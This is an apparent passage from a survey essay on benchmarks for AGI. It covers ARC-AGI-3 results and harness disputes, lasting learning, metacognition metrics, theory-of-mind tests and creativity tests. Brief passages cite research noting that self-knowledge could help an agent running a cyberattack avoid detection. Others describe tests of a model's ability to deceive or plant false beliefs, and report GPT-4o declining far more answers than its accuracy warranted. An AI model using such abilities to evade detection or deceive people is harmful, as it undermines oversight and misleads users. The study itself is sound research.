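| Experience | show a few examples, or count actions in ARC-AGI-3 | practice on similar tasks during training |

The last gap is the most serious because it's the loophole Chollet set out to close. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a system needs after the game starts, but it can't show how many similar games the system played before.

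### From under 1 percent to nearly 100

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 percent. The next table shows how quickly this changed. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's software for running every model under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to summarise long sessions.

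| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later Standard scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which describes the results that the foundation released on 4 December. The 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 appears to be a Provider Adapter score, but the foundation's table doesn't state which harness was used.

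The games in ARC-AGI-3 seem to require something that ARC-AGI-2 doesn't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 83.9 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4 and 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses might explain some of the gap between them on ARC-AGI-3, but probably not all of it.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI started looking into the harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on these games, despite having solved old mathematical problems and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells,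 so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 pictures, while level 6 of one game, vc33, alone takes a person about 50 actions.

When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* unfairly compares this score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent, which came from private games that ARC Prize made harder than the public ones.

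ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust special software. Before the release, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. The harness probably contained part of the solution to the first game, in which case people had done some of the learning for the model.

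OpenAI's two settings are different, because OpenAI hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all its customers could use them. Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply that The Decoder reports. He rules out harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings if testers state them and report the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score.

The Provider Adapter is the better choice for comparing a model with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Under the Standard harness, the model starts each move with only the notes it wrote on earlier ones. The identical conditions make it easier to compare models from different companies, but the results also depend on how well a model writes notes, a useful skill that is separate from learning the game.

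GPT-6 Astra's results support this reading. Under the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning the testers let it do. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, even with extra reasoning switched off. Most of its trouble under the Standard harness therefore seems to come from forgetting.

But the harness can't explain all of the year's progress. The best score under the official harness rose from 0.5 to 81.2 percent in eight months. Even with its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 38.3 percent on the easier public games, about a month before GPT-6 Astra almost completed the harder ones.

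### What saturation shows

In games like these, the best systems now learn unfamiliar rules with less trial and error than a typical person who completes the same level. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that has worked out the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even once they could complete the games.

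GPT-6 Astra also wrote itself short notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to plan several moves ahead. In May, Opus 4.7 had seen what the keys in cd82 did but could not turn this into a plan. ARC Prize had considered this weakness the most common, so the notes suggest progress on it.

It is less certain that the systems learn efficiently in Chollet's sense. Developers have had 25 public games to study since March and could have generated thousands more to train on. Nothing in the published results shows that they did, and such training would help less on the private games, whose rules overlap little with those of the public ones. But a score near 100 percent would not be enough to tell whether a system learned efficiently or had trained on thousands of similar games.

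One way around this problem is to control the training data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand ARC puzzles. It solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a newer 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, and these results support that. They are closer to Chollet's idea than the leading models' scores are, because we know what data the networks learned from. However, they compare learning methods rather than the systems people use.

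Counting actions also leaves out thinking, since a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and was as efficient as a person in moves, but it cost about $18,800 to run on 55 private games, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game plus a $5 bonus for each success. The higher cost doesn't make the learning less real, and prices will probably fall.

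ARC Prize said from the start, and repeated in September, that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and each level has a definite end. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn from colleagues who contradict one another, in an office where procedures change and nobody says when a task is complete. Failing ARC-AGI-3 would therefore show a clear weakness, while passing it would remove one reason to doubt that a system can learn new things.

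The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea, not just known ones. The older tests have become easy even for small teams. In the 2026 competition, four such teams scored above 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with open-source systems that run without an internet connection.

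### Learning that lasts

A system that forgot each ARC-AGI-3 game as soon as it ended could still get a perfect score. People who complete a game take about eight minutes, and they don't need to remember what they learned for the next game. Chollet's measure doesn't test retention between tasks either, because it resets the system after each one. It leaves learning over a lifetime as a possible extension.

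Much of what makes people useful at work is learning that builds up over months. A benchmark should test two parts of this learning separately. *Long-term memory storage* is the ability to retain facts and events, and GPT-5 scored zero on it in the AGI Score. *Continual learning* is the ability to acquire new skills without losing earlier ones. Neural networks have long had trouble with this because training on a new task tends to damage what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

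ARC Prize also uses the term "continual learning" for carrying a lesson from one level to the next. That is a loose use of the term, but the failures are informative. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions under the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus built on its false theory and never recovered. A test that only measured whether Opus remembered the first level would have missed the problem, because it did remember what it had learned there, which was wrong.

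Most current systems don't change their parameters while they are in use. They rely on the text they can still see and on files they write for themselves. Some results from 2026 suggest that this can work well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and small reusable programs, which it can read after the earlier conversation is gone. Its parameters don't change in response to the test games, yet it scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard.

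GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game called tu93, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added separate programs to fight guards, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. We would say that a person who improved at a game this way had learned it.

The alternative, changing the parameters during play, has also had some success. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the winning entry was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.6 percent, far more than the best language models scored at the full release, although the games were different. But it mostly searched for winning moves, and the note-taking systems have since far surpassed it.

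So notes can replace lasting changes to a model for a few hours, at least in games whose rules fit on a page, but they may not do so over months of work. The files for one game don't have to be consistent with those for another, whereas a year of notes about an office would contain outdated and contradictory entries, and the system would have to find the right one. Some skills are also hard to write down. People can learn to sort unfamiliar shapes into two groups without being able to state the rule, and a system that relies on notes might have to store the examples and look through them each time.

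Testers could measure lasting learning with a method that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used in the 1880s. He memorised lists of syllables, waited, and recorded how much less time he needed to relearn them. ARC-AGI-3 already has most of what such a test would need. For each game, the benchmark's designers have estimated the fewest actions needed by someone who knows the rules, and the number people need on their first attempt.

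Suppose a system takes 200 actions to complete a game for the first time, and the minimum is 80. A week and fifty other games later, it plays again and takes 110. It has saved 90 of a possible 120 actions, or 75 percent. The testers should use new levels with the same rules, because a system could otherwise replay a stored list of moves. They could also change one rule to see whether the system notices and corrects what it knew. And they should run a fresh copy of the system without notes or other memory of the first session, to check whether it saves actions only because the game has become easier.

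ARC Prize doesn't yet know how well people would do on such a test, because it allowed each participant only one attempt at each game. Inviting some of them back a week later would be fairly cheap. The systems could use their notes during the test, since its purpose is to measure whether the learning lasts.

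## How can a benchmark test whether a system knows its own limits?

When Opus 4.7 carried a false theory from one level of ka59 to the next, it needed to notice that the theory no longer fitted and then respond. Both are part of metacognition, which Burnell and colleagues divide into three abilities. *Metacognitive knowledge* is what a system knows about its own abilities and habits, for instance that it often miscounts objects in pictures. *Monitoring* is keeping track of how a task is going, such as noticing that two counts of the same picture disagree. *Control* is acting on that information, perhaps by counting again or asking someone.

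Ordinary accuracy scores don't measure whether a system knows its own limits. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark built on the distinction between monitoring and control, points out that these scores can't separate a model that is equally confident in all its answers from one that can identify which of them to trust.

Metacognition supports learning, because a student who knows which chapters she has mastered can spend her time on the others. "Levels of AGI" counts learning new skills as metacognitive in itself. Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a separate faculty and count only the choice of what and how to study as metacognition. Their division is more useful for a benchmark, since a system could learn quickly and still misjudge when it has learned enough.

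The other reason is safety. Morris and colleagues argue that people can hand over much control only to a system that knows when to consult them. But Barkan, Black and Sourbut note that the same ability makes an agent carrying out a cyberattack harder to catch, because the agent can predict which steps will fail (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025). That risk seems to be a further reason to measure the ability.

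### Calibration and telling right from wrong

Most tests of monitoring ask a system how likely its answer is to be right and compare its confidence with the results. A system is *calibrated* if it is right on 80 percent of the answers to which it gives 80 percent confidence. To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and take

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

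The *Brier score* works on single answers:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

Neither isolates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For that, testers move a cutoff along the confidence scale and plot the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The *area under the curve* (AUC) has a simple meaning:

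AUC = P(a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one) + ½ × P(they get the same).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A always reports 70 percent confidence. System B reports 100 percent when it is right and 99 percent when it is wrong. System C reports 90 percent on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. It reports 40 percent on the other 40 questions and gets 16 of them right.

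| System | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. System B looks very overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but anyone who learned that it gives 99 percent confidence only to its wrong answers could find every mistake. Poor calibration is often easy to fix by rescaling the confidence scores afterwards, but rescaling can't fix a low AUC because it doesn't change the order of the answers. A benchmark should therefore report ECE and AUC separately and treat a low AUC as the more serious weakness.

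AUC has a flaw of its own, which Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, set out to correct. It tends to rise when the task gets easier, because right answers then rest on stronger evidence than errors do. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory. Suppose a system has to sort sentences into positive and negative, and it labels as positive 84 percent of the positive sentences (its hit rate) and 16 percent of the negative ones (its false-alarm rate). Its sensitivity is

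d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1 − (−1) = 2,

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. *Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings the system gave. If meta-d′ is 1.6, the ratio of the two is 0.8, so the system's ratings make less than full use of the information behind its answers.

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three of these two-way tasks, each with at least 10,000 sentences. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5's AUC varied across tasks along with its d′, but its ratio did not differ significantly. A tester who looked only at AUC would have concluded that GPT-5's self-monitoring varied, when it was mainly the difficulty of the tasks that varied.

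Meta-d′ was designed for questions with two possible answers, so *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) replaces it with a measure of information for open-ended questions. Across four models and 224,000 trials, the best model's confidence carried about twice as much information about whether its answers were correct as the worst model's did. A model's accuracy did not predict how informative its confidence was. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the two were inversely related, but that result came largely from an automatic marker with a bias related to answer length. Any error in marking the answers also distorts the measure of self-knowledge.

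### Predicting success before and after the work

Barkan and colleagues asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within Anthropic's Claude family.

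In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half, and its profits rose. But its AUC did not improve, so it had learned to be more cautious without learning much about which contracts to avoid. All the models made approximately rational choices given their estimates of their chances of success, but they decided poorly because those estimates were too high.

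Longer jobs produced worse results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write changes to real software for 100 tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then inspected each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
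| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were slightly more informative when the copy saw only the task and not the finished work, perhaps because plausible-looking code is reassuring, but with 100 tasks that difference could be chance. Claude's average estimate also fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through a job to 17 percent three quarters of the way through, and it fell about as much on jobs that succeeded as on jobs that failed.

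Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration. It lowered GPT's estimates equally for good and bad work, which simple rescaling would have done better. It lowered Claude's and Gemini's estimates more for bad work, so these models may have been detecting errors they had otherwise overlooked, but the samples were again too small to be sure. The reviewing copy hadn't written the code, so Kaddour and colleagues measured something close to ordinary code review. A benchmark would also need to ask the system that did the work for its own estimate.

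All these models are older than the best systems of late 2026, so the figures may have improved a great deal. Stronger systems also make the test harder to build, because a system that gets 97 percent of questions right makes too few mistakes for testers to tell whether it can spot them. Testers would do better to choose tasks that each system fails about half the time, as Barkan and colleagues did, and to use many more than 100 of them.

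Overconfidence alone doesn't put a system below people, who are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models predicted their own results on trivia and drawing-interpretation questions about as accurately as people did, or better. A benchmark for AGI needs to compare how accurately models and people predict their own results on its tasks.

### Declining to answer and asking for help

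Tests of control measure what a system does when it is uncertain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) includes unanswerable questions, such as mathematics problems with a necessary number missing. Large models were little better than much smaller ones at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models more accurate but worse at declining. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but answer anyway. If so, they fail at control rather than monitoring, and a benchmark that combines both in one score would not show the difference.

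An experiment with GPT-4o suggests a similar gap. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and it answered 63.7 percent correctly. When it was free to decline, it declined 56.6 percent of the questions, got 30.0 percent right and got 13.4 percent wrong. Per hundred questions, it gave up about 34 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

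GPT-4o could probably have chosen much better which questions to answer. The probabilities it assigned to its answers had an AUC of 0.90. If it had answered only the 43 percent of questions with the highest probabilities, it should have got roughly nine in ten right, but it got 69 percent of those it chose to answer. The instructions may partly explain why its choices followed the probabilities only loosely. They falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised that it was better to be "safe than sorry", without specifying the penalty for a mistake.

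Testers should tell the system how bad each outcome would be, because otherwise they can't distinguish bad judgement from a preference for caution. Models respond to this information. When Servajean and Servajean told the three models they tested that one of the two possible answers was risky, the models usually needed more evidence before giving that answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task.

Declining is a crude response when a colleague could supply what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs, in such a way that it can't finish without asking. Its score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of the gaps that the agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that were needed. The usual formula for such a score is

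F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that faces four gaps and asks six questions, three of them about real gaps, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.6. Asking about everything would raise recall to 1 but lower precision. Rewarding a medium-sized model for this score in training made it better at asking, so the skill can be learned. Developers could therefore train for the benchmark, so a held-out test should use unfamiliar kinds of gaps.

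### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard?

A language model's training text includes many remarks about which questions are difficult. The model could learn from them to sound unsure about obscure dates and confident about capital cities, without monitoring its own knowledge. Servajean and Servajean think this doesn't matter in practice, since users only care whether the confidence is accurate. "Levels of AGI" judges systems by results, which seems consistent with that view. But how a system arrives at its confidence affects how far to trust a good score. A general sense of difficulty will mislead a system wherever its own weaknesses are unusual, which is where users most need a warning.

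In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this by comparing models with one another. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question on six benchmarks. If models know their own limits, a model that is confident about a question should do better on it than one that isn't. The correlation between differences in confidence and differences in success was close to zero on most benchmarks (0.037 on a set of factual questions) and disappeared between models of similar accuracy. In six of seven comparisons, the average opinion of all 20 models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgement did. For Claude 3 Haiku on the factual questions, the average opinion had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own judgement.

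This is good evidence that much of what models express is a shared idea of what is hard, but weaker evidence that they have no self-knowledge at all. Averaging 20 opinions removes noise regardless of which model they are about. Models also tend to have similar strengths, so there may be little to know about any one of them in particular. On three benchmarks in the same study, a simple count of words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in a model's reasoning predicted its success better than the model's own yes-or-no answer, which suggests the reasoning contained signs of trouble that the answer did not reflect.

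Mathematics no longer seems to be an exception, because Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models were solving the problems before saying whether they could. They don't count this as metacognition, but a benchmark that scores results arguably should, because trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether you can solve it. That method doesn't work for someone who must say in advance whether a month's work is feasible. Testers who want a forecast can switch off the reasoning, as Barkan and colleagues did for their short tasks, or ask about jobs too long to attempt first.

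Another approach infers a model's confidence from its choices instead of asking for it. Researchers study metacognition in animals by letting them skip difficult trials, and *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method for models. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman then tests whether the model keeps the questions it had previously answered correctly, after controlling for cues such as topic and length. Many of the models did, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and newer models tended to do better. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who was always right, so a low score can also reflect a general tendency not to delegate.

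In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers for no reason, so Ackerman compares the results with those from a version in which the model is told that its earlier answer was "lost in transmission". Success was modest, and OpenAI's GPT models were the only ones for which Ackerman could exclude all the other explanations tested.

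Kumaran and colleagues recorded the internal activity of the model Gemma 3 27B on questions where it was sure and questions where it was unsure, then added the difference to its activity on new questions. Depending on the direction and strength of this change, the model declined to answer between 7.0 and 66.5 percent of the new questions. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so it can't explain the variation. However, the researchers had defined "sure" partly by how little probability the model gave to declining. Some of the effect may therefore come from pushing the model directly towards or away from the "decline" option, without changing how sure it was of its answer.

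There is also a limit to what a model can learn about itself. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of the training. The predictions followed actual accuracy on questions close to the training material, but on less similar questions they followed the model's consistency, meaning how strongly it favoured one option over the rest.

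A model that predicts its accuracy from the consistency of its answers is using information about itself, not just repeating what people say about hard questions. But if it consistently gives the same wrong answer, its predictions will be far too high. Yax and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence in what they perceive also follows consistency more closely than accuracy. A benchmark should include common misconceptions, on which a system is likely to be confidently wrong, and report those results separately.

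A system might use the wording of questions to guess which ones it can answer. Testers could rule this out by teaching two copies of the system different things. For example, they could invent 200 facts about a fictional town and have each copy study a different half. A day later, before either copy may open its notes, both would say which of 200 questions about those facts they expect to answer. Copies that judged only by how hard the questions seemed would pick the same ones. If each copy picks the half it studied, it knows something about itself that it couldn't have read anywhere else. People could take the same test.

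## Are social understanding and creativity abilities of their own, and can they be tested?

Morris and colleagues count both a system's knowledge of which tasks it will fail and its knowledge of what the person it is helping already knows as metacognition, though a system may have the first without the second. Burnell and colleagues put the understanding of other people under social cognition, which they divide into three parts. *Social perception* is reading facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. *Theory of mind* is working out what others believe, want, intend or feel. *Social skills* are the ability to act on these perceptions and inferences, and include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception.

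A system can have one of these three abilities without the others. It might hear that a customer is annoyed without realising that the customer thinks a parcel is lost. It might also persuade people with well-written arguments that are not tailored to what a particular listener believes. A benchmark therefore needs to test all three, although publishing tests of persuasion and deception has its own risks.

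### A false-belief test, step by step

Most existing tests are about theory of mind. The story about Sally's marble is a *false-belief test*, a method that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner described in 1983. In another story of this kind, Nadia leaves her keys in a drawer and goes for a walk. While she is out, Omar moves them to a coat pocket. Where will Nadia look first when she comes back?

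The right answer is the drawer, because Nadia doesn't know that Omar moved the keys. Children under about four usually choose the coat pocket, where the keys really are. Testers also ask where the keys are now and where Nadia left them. Someone who gets these questions wrong has lost track of the story, so their first answer isn't evidence about their theory of mind.

A good test adds a second version in which Nadia watches Omar through the window, so the correct answer is the coat pocket. A system that had learned from thousands of these stories that the character always looks in the original place would get the first version right and the second wrong. It would score 100 percent on a test that left out the second version.

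Other standard tests use irony, hints and *faux pas*, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it is hurtful. A guest might call the curtains ugly, unaware that the host made them. *CogToM* (2026) gives an example of a hint, in which a remark about a room's temperature is really a request to close the window.

### The dispute over language models

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed classic theory-of-mind tests without being trained to, and suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman replied in a paper titled "Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks". Letting Nadia look through the window is that kind of alteration, since it hardly changes the wording but reverses the answer.

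*Playing repeated games with large language models* reports that GPT-4 then passed variants that GPT-3.5 had failed. The dispute continued because testers kept making the stories harder. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later test on which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did only slightly better than chance.

A failure on an altered story is good evidence that a model was matching patterns. A later success is harder to interpret, since the altered stories may have entered the training data. Kosinski included control trials to rule out simple shortcuts, but Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, want researchers to go further and rule out other explanations, such as learned associations between words, one at a time, as researchers who study theory of mind in animals already do.

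Associations between words might explain some of people's success too. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how Trott and colleagues measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each possible ending of a false-belief story. If those probabilities fully accounted for people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce theory of mind. A benchmark that scores only results can leave this question open, but it must use new stories, because a system that relies on familiar wording will fail when the wording changes.

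### Recent results on written tests

On the older tests, models have largely caught up with people. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a comparison of three models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on irony, hints and stories about puzzling behaviour, equally well on false beliefs, and worse only on faux pas. The paper also summarises a study in which six models averaged 81 percent on five tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56 percent. But the human figure came from the studies that first validated the tests, so people and models did not take them under the same conditions.

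*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports that LLMs match adults on questions about nested mental states, such as what Omar thinks Nadia believes about the keys. GPT-5 also earned both points that Hendrycks and colleagues award for theory of mind. These require matching human accuracy on two written benchmarks, 87.5 percent on FANToM and 85.4 percent on ToMBench.

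Written tests can still distinguish between models. *CogToM* has more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds, and scores varied considerably among 22 models, including GPT-5.1. It is therefore useful for ranking models, but they still answer every question by reading about people in a text.

### Does answering questions predict behaviour with people?

People with better theory of mind are usually more socially competent and cooperate more, according to research cited by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* The link is much less certain for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting correctly what someone will do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is acting on that prediction. Models' actions don't consistently match their stated predictions.

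Gong and colleagues tested the link by improving models' theory of mind and checking whether the models became more helpful. They used four methods on GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Two gave the model instructions, such as to take the other person's perspective, and two gave it extra training. The methods raised scores on existing theory-of-mind benchmarks. The models then held conversations with simulated users.

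No method produced a statistically significant improvement on practical tasks, such as solving mathematics problems, writing code and editing documents. GPT-4o and its simulated users got 83.2 percent of the academic questions right before the changes, and the best method added a quarter of a point. GPT-4o improved significantly in emotional support conversations, but the largest overall gain for either model was 0.21 points, and the best versions scored about 7.5. Extra training also made the Llama model's replies significantly less ethical.

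Real users hardly noticed the gains, which Gong and colleagues conclude were often too subtle for people to perceive. A hundred people each chose a problem, such as a job crisis, and discussed it over three rounds, ranking anonymous replies from different versions of a model.

This is good evidence that developers can raise a theory-of-mind score without making a model much better with people, but weaker evidence that the scores are uninformative. Helping with a physics question may require little theory of mind, and the changes may have been too small to matter. To find out whether the scores predict anything, researchers would have to compare many models not trained for the tests and see whether the higher-scoring ones also worked better with real partners.

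There is a plausible reason why someone might do well on written tests of social understanding but struggle in conversation. *Large language models for autism* notes that autistic people often interpret others through conscious, deliberate reasoning, while most people do it automatically. Deliberate reasoning can produce the right answer to a written question, which states all the relevant facts and asks about one of them. In a conversation, nobody prompts you to think about what the other person believes.

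### Testing social skill directly

Some newer benchmarks therefore make the system act. *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in agents acting in an environment. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a model can plan and act to give someone else a particular belief. This is also a useful test of deception, since the belief could be false.

Negotiation is probably the easiest social skill to score. Suppose a system and a person negotiate an office lease, and each has a private list of what the terms are worth. The system gets 80 points for winning on rent and 20 for winning on the starting date. For the person, these values are reversed.

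| Deal | System | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise halfway on both | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| System wins on rent, person wins on date | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| System wins on both | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The second deal is the best for the pair, but the system can find it only by learning that the person cares more about the date. Testers should report both the system's points and the pair's total, because a system that just wears people down would earn a very high score for itself. They can also pause halfway and ask the system which term matters more to the person. If it answers "the date" but then keeps proposing a compromise on everything, it has the information and isn't using it.

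A weakness of such tests is that the result depends on the partner. A simulated partner is cheap and behaves the same way every time, but a system might learn to exploit its habits. Human partners cost more, and testers need many of them to average out differences in temperament. Human partners seem worth the money when the goal is to compare systems with people. They should negotiate by text without knowing whether the other side is a person or a machine.

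### What counts as creative

Creativity is harder to test because people disagree about what a good result is. By the standard definition, a creative product is both novel and of high quality. This excludes a random string of words, which is novel but worthless, and a perfect copy of a famous painting, which is good but not novel.

Many creativity tests measure *divergent thinking*, the ability to come up with many different ideas, which is only the first stage of creative work. In the Alternative Uses Task, a person lists unusual uses for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is an ordinary use and serving as a paperweight is a more creative one. Human raters usually judge the answers, which is slow and subjective.

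The Divergent Association Task avoids raters. The test-taker names ten words that are as different from one another as possible, and a computer calculates

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the 45 word pairs).

The similarity of two words depends on how often they occur in the same contexts. "Shoes" and "soccer" are fairly similar, while "rosemary" and "prickle" are much less similar. The 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' dataset had an average score of 80.9, which means an average similarity of about 0.19.

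In people, scores on this task correlate with scores on other creativity tests. But a program that drew ten nouns at random from a dictionary would probably also do well without being creative, because the task measures novelty and barely measures quality. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) used a variant that takes appropriateness into account. Small models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave appropriate but less novel answers.

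Expert panels can judge both novelty and quality. In the *consensual assessment technique*, several experts in a field, such as published poets, independently rate a set of poems against one another. They use their own sense of what is creative, without a scoring guide. Individual experts often disagree, but averaging helps. If the ratings of any two experts correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *n* experts is

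n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If ten experts rate the poems and the average correlation between two experts' ratings is only 0.3, the reliability of their averaged ratings is 0.81, which is good enough to compare groups of poems. The experts must not know which poems came from a machine. Even then, agreement only shows that they share a standard, and they may undervalue work that breaks with the conventions they were trained in.

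### How do people and models compare?

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, used the ten-word task to compare models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several leading models scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any model.

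That second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the top half of any group beats the group's average. A fair test would compare the top half of people with the top half of a model's answers. If the scores in Zhuo and colleagues' dataset follow a bell curve, the top half of people averages about 86, five points above the overall average, through selection alone. A model whose scores vary little would gain less from the same selection, so the best people may well be ahead, but this comparison can't show by how much.

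Other studies disagree even about whether people or models score higher on average. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite a study of 9,198 people and 215,542 model answers in which people did slightly better on the ten-word task. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such contradictions to differences in method.

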